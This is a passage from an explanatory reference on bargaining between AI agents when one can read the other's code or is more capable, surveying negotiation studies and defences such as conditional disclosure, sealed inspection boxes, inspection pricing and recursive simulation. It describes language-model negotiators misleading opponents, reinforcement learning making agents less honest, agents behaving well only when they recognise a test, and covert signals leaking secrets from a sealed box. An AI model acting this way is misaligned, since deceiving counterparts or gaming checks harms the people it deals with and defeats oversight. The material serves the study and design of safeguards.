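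The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus agents rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. But a survey this small could easily miss a moderate preference for Opus, so it doesn't establish that people couldn't notice the disadvantage.

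An owner couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. Anthropic also reports that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the effect of model size, also in 2025.

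Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the mixed markets isolate the effect of the model reasonably well, but they don't show how Opus got better prices. Opus may have opened with higher demands, as it did with the ruby (it asked for $60, Haiku for $40), conceded more slowly, or found more eager buyers. Its advantage isn't evidence that it predicted what its opponent would do, let alone that it read its opponent.

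### Giving one side the other's limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues kept ability equal by running both agents in each negotiation on the same model, and varied the information the agents had. The agents had up to six rounds to agree on the price of a cheap grocery item, and in each round both named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's demand, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers gave each agent either its opponent's price limit or only the range from which they had drawn that limit.

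An informed agent took less than half the surplus with every model, as described earlier. Comparing its share with what the same agent got when neither side knew the other's limit better shows how much the information helped. The table gives each side's average share of the surplus, in percent, over 80 negotiations per condition.

| Model | Seller, neither informed | Seller, only seller informed | Buyer, neither informed | Buyer, only buyer informed |
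|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 29 | 53 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 28 | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 33 | 49 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 41 | 44 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 | 42 | 40 | 35 |

Learning the opponent's limit made the agent worse off in all ten comparisons. In the commitment game, being able to read the other side also hurt the reader, but only because the other side expected to be read and changed its choice. In the ten comparisons, the uninformed side had the same information about its opponent's limit in both conditions, so the loss probably came mainly from how the informed agent used what it knew, and that agent would have done better to ignore the information.

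The passage that introduces the paper's conditions defines the two one-sided ones the opposite way from the table above. If that definition were right, the informed side would have done better, as theory predicts. But the abstract, the results section and the honesty scores all fit the table, so the definition is probably a mistake. Running the code that Miceli-Barone and colleagues released could settle the question.

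The informed agents also tried to mislead their opponents. In one negotiation, a seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 offered the item at $1.95 and presented this as a tiny markup over cost. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. It rated the uninformed agents as slightly too trusting. The deception didn't bring the informed agents a better price.

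When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward agents for financial gain, the agents became better at bargaining and less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and reduced the two sides' combined gains. An agent that currently fails to use what it reads in another agent might therefore learn to exploit that information through training.

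This experiment isolates one fact that an agent might discover by reading its opponent. The researchers supplied the limit directly, so the agent didn't have to find it in code, judge whether it was reliable or choose which of many facts to use. The agent also learned nothing about how its opponent would respond to an offer, which a purchasing agent with a copy of the sales agent could find out by testing.

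### The experiment that is missing

The studies differ in which inequality they include.

| Study | Who can inspect whom | Ability | What the researchers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Tseng and colleagues | adversary can query KataGo | KataGo is a much better player | search, defences and, in the first study, the accuracy of the simulation |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | both read each other's code | equal | the models' goals |
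| Anthropic | neither | Opus or Haiku | which model represents each person |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | neither | equal | who knows the other's limit |

None of these experiments tests how bargaining between language-model agents changes when only one agent can read the other's code. We therefore can't infer from them how much a purchasing agent would gain from having a copy of the sales agent, or whether such access would help a weaker model more than a stronger one.

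A suitable experiment, designed here for this reference, would not be hard to build. Two agents would bargain under four conditions, in which neither, only the buyer, only the seller, or both could read the other agent's prompt and run a copy of that agent. Researchers would repeat this with two strong models, two weak ones, and one of each. Some inspecting agents would receive only the other side's limit, to separate the value of knowing it from the value of testing a copy. Others would receive an unrelated agent's prompt, to check whether extra text alone changes how a model bargains.

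In half of the trials, experimenters should tell the readable agent's owner about the inspection and let the owner rewrite the prompt before bargaining starts. A warned owner might install a rule like the one that rejected any offer below 90. Without this comparison, an experiment might show an advantage for the reader that exists only because nobody warned the other side.

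## What a readable or weaker agent can do

An owner who knows that another agent can read its agent can do more than rewrite a prompt. Randomising and committing in advance are two options that earlier examples covered. The owner can also limit what the reader learns, ask for evidence about the reader's own program, raise the price of reading, or threaten to stop dealing with a reader that takes too much. Several of these remedies fail if the readable side can't check anything about the reader. (Numbers and results without a named source are this reference's own.)

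### Conditional disclosure

In the war example, a strong country wanted to prove its strength, but inspectors would also have found its weak point. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton let the country disclose everything only if the reader has already committed not to misuse the information. Each side hands its decisions to a device, and the game runs as follows.

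1. Each side learns its own private facts, such as its strength and its weak point.
2. Both sides submit their devices at the same time. A device contains a disclosure rule and an action rule, and both rules can depend on which device the other side submitted.
3. If the other side's device is the expected one, the disclosure rule hands over the private facts. The facts are verifiable, so a weak country can't pass itself off as strong.
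4. If both devices are the expected ones, the action rules carry out an agreed plan. If one side has submitted anything else, the other side's device punishes it and tells it nothing.

Suppose the plan gives a strong country 0.52 of the territory and a weak one 0.22, with no war and no sneak attack.

| | Reader | Strong country | Weak country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country stays closed | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
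| Both sides submit the expected devices | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| One side deviates and they go to war | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Neither side gains by deviating. If the reader submits a device that would attack the weak point, the country's device discloses nothing and rejects every offer, so the reader averages 0.54 from war. If the country submits a device that discloses nothing, the reader's device offers nothing, and the country gets only what it can win by fighting.

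The punisher has to keep its secrets from the deviator. If the reader learned the weak point before the war, it would average 0.59 instead of 0.54, and the country would lose another 0.08. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that some earlier devices disclosed secrets unconditionally, which let a deviator exploit the punisher in this way.

Their main result is a folk theorem, meaning a description of all the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium. With the devices, players can sustain any payoffs that some plan can produce, as long as each player, whatever its private facts, gets at least what it could secure on average if the others tried to minimize its payoff while keeping their own facts secret. No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. Because disclosure is verifiable here, a plan doesn't have to ensure that nobody has a reason to lie about private facts. Without verifiable disclosure,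 that condition applies too, and in some bargaining problems no efficient plan meets it.

Like Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, these devices cooperate only with one particular counterpart. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that runs its opponent to see whether it would disclose and follow the plan, and then does the same. With a small probability ε, the program discloses and follows the plan without checking, which stops the two programs from running each other forever. A shared random signal makes both skip the check together. A deviator can exploit the skipped checks, but gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, the limit is about 2% of u.

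All of this requires the country's device to examine the reader's device. If it can't, it has to treat an honest reader and an attacker alike, so the country discloses nothing, just as it did without the devices. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a reader that can't itself be inspected. It also doesn't help an agent whose opponent already has its full code, because that agent has no secrets left to withhold.

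However, the reader only has to show the device that will govern its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in modules, so that an owner can expose the code for an agent's strategy without exposing its private information.

### Inspection inside a sealed box

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies inspect each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They report only the two devices' decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

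*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for an inventor who wants funding. The inventor has to describe the idea before anyone will pay for it, but a buyer who has heard the description can use the idea without paying. In the proposal, both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that outsiders can't see into. The agents discuss the invention there, and only their final decisions come out. If they don't agree on a price, the buyer never sees the idea.

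Even a one-word message from the box can reveal a secret it was not meant to reveal. Suppose the box lets the reader's copy send out either "strong" or "weak". The reader's owner could tell the copy to say "strong" if the weak point is in the first location and "weak" if it is in the second. The owner would then make the low offer without knowing the country's strength and attack the weak point. This earns the reader 0.75 on average, slightly more than the 0.74 it would get from an honest report of strength.

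The readable side therefore needs to control the message's meaning as well as its length. It could insist that the box run a simple inspection program approved by both sides, instead of a copy of the reader. It would then have to check only that program and the box, and the rest of the reader's code could stay hidden. This version works under one-sided inspection as long as the reader has no other copy of the readable agent.

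The hardware isn't perfectly secure either. According to a summary of the proposal in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the inventor can encrypt the secret across several independent hardware providers, so that a break-in at one doesn't reveal it. The agents may also make mistakes, such as overpaying, but limits on what they can spend or accept preserve most of the gains.

### Making the stronger side easy to check

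A reader that wants to be trusted could hand its final decision to a short program that a weaker agent can understand. For example, a large purchasing model might work out what to offer, while a program of a few lines sends only offers in a fixed format and never goes back on an accepted price. The sales agent would have to read the short program and confirm that the large model has no other way to act or send messages.

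The stronger agent could also find a proof and leave the weaker agent to check it, which is easier. In a prover-verifier arrangement, a strong prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, which sets tests that the prover would probably fail if its claim were false. In a standard example, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to it, and the prover claims that their colours differ. The verifier puts the balls behind its back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the prover would have to guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can accept the claim without being able to see the difference itself.

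The verifier hasn't learned which ball is red. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof because it convinces the verifier of a claim and reveals nothing else. They can also construct such proofs for claims about hidden data. For example, a sales agent could prove that its lowest acceptable price is under $60 without revealing the price, so the buyer would know that a $60 offer could succeed.

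A reader could prove something about its own hidden program in the same way. It would publish a fingerprint of the program, a short code that practically no other file shares. It would then prove that the program with this fingerprint copies whatever action it finds in the readable agent's code. In the one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides defected because the reader could switch to defection without the other side noticing. A different program would have a different fingerprint, so the readable agent's designer could safely choose cooperation, as long as the fingerprinted program is the one that plays.

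Such proofs establish much less about a large language model than a bargaining partner would want. They can show that a model with a given fingerprint produced a particular output from a particular input, but not what it would do with other inputs. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than running the model. Engineers can prove limits on the behaviour of small neural networks, but there is no practical way to prove that a large language model will never misuse a weak point it has found.

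DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so agents from different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers planned for it. A short program that limits what the model can do is easier to check than the model itself.

### A price that deters theft but not checking

Cheap reading helped both sides in the trust game, but only expensive reading preserved the partnership in the password game. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) combine the two problems in a game where an intermediate price is best.

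Alice can walk out, which gives both players 0, or deal with Bob, who can also walk out. If they deal, Bob chooses between a joint project, where he protects his profits with a password, and a guessing game that strongly favours him. Alice can pay c to read Bob first, which reveals his password or his number, depending on which game he chose. The table gives approximate payoffs, with Alice's first.

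| | Alice trusts Bob without reading | Alice reads Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob chooses the joint project** | 100, 100 | 200 − c, 0 |
| **Bob chooses the guessing game** | −150, 150 | 150 − c, −150 |

If Alice can't read Bob, he prefers the guessing game, so she walks out. If reading is free, she always reads him, so he walks out. He would lose 150 in the guessing game, and in the joint project she would steal his profits and leave him slightly worse off than if he had stayed away.

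Now suppose that reading costs 101. Reading a Bob who has chosen the joint project raises Alice's payoff by only 100 before the cost, so theft alone doesn't justify it. Reading a Bob who has chosen the guessing game raises her payoff by 300. Alice has to decide whether to read before she knows which game he has chosen, so both players randomise. She reads him a quarter of the time, which is just enough to remove his incentive to switch to the guessing game. He chooses that game about one time in 200. (Kovařík and colleagues print one in 400, but their payoffs imply one in 200.)

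Alice averages about 99 and Bob about 75. Alice still steals Bob's profits when she reads him and finds the joint project, but both do much better than they would by walking out.

With these payoffs, any price between 100 and 180 can make both sides better off. Alice prefers a price just above 100, such as 101, while Bob averages about 75 at any price in the range. If Alice paid the 101 to Bob as a fee instead of spending it on analysis, he would average about 100. The fee wouldn't tempt him to cheat, because he would collect it whichever game he chose.

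Putting a price on reading works even when inspection is one-sided, because the readable agent doesn't need to know anything about the reader's program. It does need to control the price, which is possible with a closed model but not with one whose weights anyone can download. If theft is worth more to the reader than protection, any price high enough to prevent theft will also prevent honest checks.

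### Noticing exploitation without understanding it

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker agent that can't work out how its opponent is exploiting it but can notice that something is wrong. In the paper's main game, a sender gets 1 unit in each of 12 rounds and offers some of it to a receiver, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing for that round.

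The receiver believes it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers after a rejection, up to different limits. The receiver turns down low offers if it thinks the sender will improve them. If it thinks the offers are random, it accepts any offer, because a rejection wouldn't affect the next one.

The real sender reasons one level deeper and can predict what the receiver will conclude. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which persuades the receiver that the offers are random, and then sharply cuts what it offers. The receiver doesn't change its mind, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce this sequence as any other. Depending on its preferences, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

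Alon and colleagues give the receiver two extra checks. One compares its total earnings with the range it expects from each type of sender. The other uses file compression to test whether the offers look typical, since a run of similar low offers compresses more than a random sequence. If no type of sender passes both checks, the receiver rejects every offer for the rest of the game. This takes away the sender's profit but also reduces the receiver's income.

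In the simulations, the deeper sender knew how the checks worked and still posed as a random sender. But to avoid detection it had to vary its offers and give the receiver more, so the gap between their incomes shrank. A sender that valued a deal only if it kept more than half of each unit stopped dealing with the receiver under all but the loosest settings, because it could no longer gain from deceiving the receiver.

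The checks reduce exploitation but don't end it. A random sender would give the receiver 0.5 per round on average, or 6 over the game. If the receiver raises the alarm only when its total falls in the lowest 5% of what a random sender would give, a deceptive sender has to give about 4.2 and can keep the other 7.8. The receiver could tighten the check, but it would then mistake random senders for deceivers more often. Alon and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each of 25 combinations of settings and found that the strictest ones lowered the receiver's earnings against random senders.

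Alon and colleagues also test the idea in a repeated zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables. One player knows which table applies, and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves. A threat to stop cooperating is useless in a zero-sum game, so when the checks raise an alarm, the weaker player switches to the strategy that limits its worst possible loss. They report broadly similar findings for the two games.

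The receiver needs no access to the sender's program, so this defence still works under one-sided inspection. Being readable helps the receiver, because the sender can verify that the threat is real. But the defence depends on repeated dealings and on a sender that wants them to continue. It would not stop a single sneak attack, and a spiteful sender might be happy to see both sides lose their income.

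### Proving which code will run

A reader can draw conclusions from a copy of an agent's code only if the same code later makes the agent's decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an obstacle to their own scheme, since an agent has to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour.

Some processors can load a program into protected memory, calculate its fingerprint and sign a statement that the program with this fingerprint is running. The other side compares the fingerprint with that of the code it inspected. If the owner has changed even one character of the code, the fingerprints won't match.

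For an AI agent, the fingerprint has to cover the prompt and the list of tools as well as the model, because a new prompt can change the agent's behaviour completely. The signed statement also doesn't cover what the owner does elsewhere. A supplier could run the approved sales agent on one machine and use another machine to cancel the deals that agent makes. Only a contract, or control over the account that makes the payments, would prevent this.

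A reader could use the same hardware to prove that a short, readable program limits what the reader can do. This would make the inspection less one-sided and supply what the earlier proof about the reader's program in the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks.

### Agents that recognise a test

A reader with the right code can still misjudge an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. In the trust game, suppose a dishonest AI recognises Alice's check with probability r and then pretends to be honest. If Alice checks every time, Bobble earns 150r on average from a dishonest AI and 25 from an honest one, so Bobble does better with the dishonest AI if r is greater than one sixth. Above that level, no amount of checking keeps Bobble honest, so Alice walks out.

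Alice could run two checks and trust the AI only if it passed both. If the AI recognised each check independently with probability r, r could rise to about 41% before the arrangement failed. But if some feature of the sandbox always revealed the test, a second check in the same sandbox would add nothing.

Designers can try to hide the difference between a test and the real encounter. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme, a program can't see how many levels of simulation lie above it, because otherwise it could cooperate in simulations and defect in reality. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses the same uncertainty to give agents a reason to cooperate.

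In their scheme, two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma first watch a simulation of themselves playing it. If the simulated agents watched nothing, the real agents would know they were real because they had seen a simulation, and they would defect. So the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and the agents in that one watch another. At each level, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running a further simulation, which ends the chain. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

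Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. With a refusal rate of 1%, an agent about to choose has a 1% chance of being real. If it defects and is real, it gets 3. If it defects and is simulated, the agents watching it see this and defect too, as do all the agents above them, so the real payoff is 0. Defection therefore earns 0.03 on average, compared with 2 for cooperation.

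Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. It can therefore support cooperation, but also unfair arrangements in which one agent must sometimes accept exploitation. Both sides must submit agents that the device can run, so a reader that refuses to be simulated can't take part. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to join only if each expects to do better with the device than without it.

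Some tasks are easier to simulate convincingly than others. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf and give her a program that chooses the amount. The programs receive only lists of numbers from earlier simulations, so if Cecile's computer is secure, they can't tell which run is real. But if the programs had to donate through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems to simulate this. Most commercial agents would be closer to the second case, since they search the web, read messages and use outside services.

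### Who would have to trust a third party

Alice and Bob must both trust Cecile to run their programs, keep the contents secret and pay out the amounts the final run produces. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a mediator with a larger role, which receives exact information about both sides and uses it to draw up an agreement without revealing the details to the negotiating agents.

In the war example, a mediator could inspect the country, learn its strength and weak point, and announce only the division, 0.52 for a strong country or 0.22 for a weak one. The country wouldn't need to read the reader's code. The reader would have to accept the division in advance. Otherwise, it could infer the country's strength from the announcement and offer a strong country 0.5 instead. The reader has a reason to accept because it averages 0.72 with the mediator and 0.70 without.

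The country would still have to trust the mediator with its weak point. That information is worth 0.05 to the reader, so the mediator has to expect to lose more than that if it sells the information. A company that hosts one side's model and also runs its own agents would be a poor mediator, because it could use the information itself.

Intermediaries also charge for their services. *Conditional Recall* (2025) considers sellers of information who can't safely let buyers inspect it. If they hide it, buyers will pay only an average price, so the sellers with the most valuable information leave and the market eventually collapses. Lawyers or other trusted intermediaries can prevent this, but they may take much of the value.

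Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptographic tools might replace someone like Cecile. The two sides would run the simulation jointly, and neither would learn anything if either departed from its part of the computation. Both sides would then have to trust the software instead of a person, and a weaker agent might need outside help to check it.
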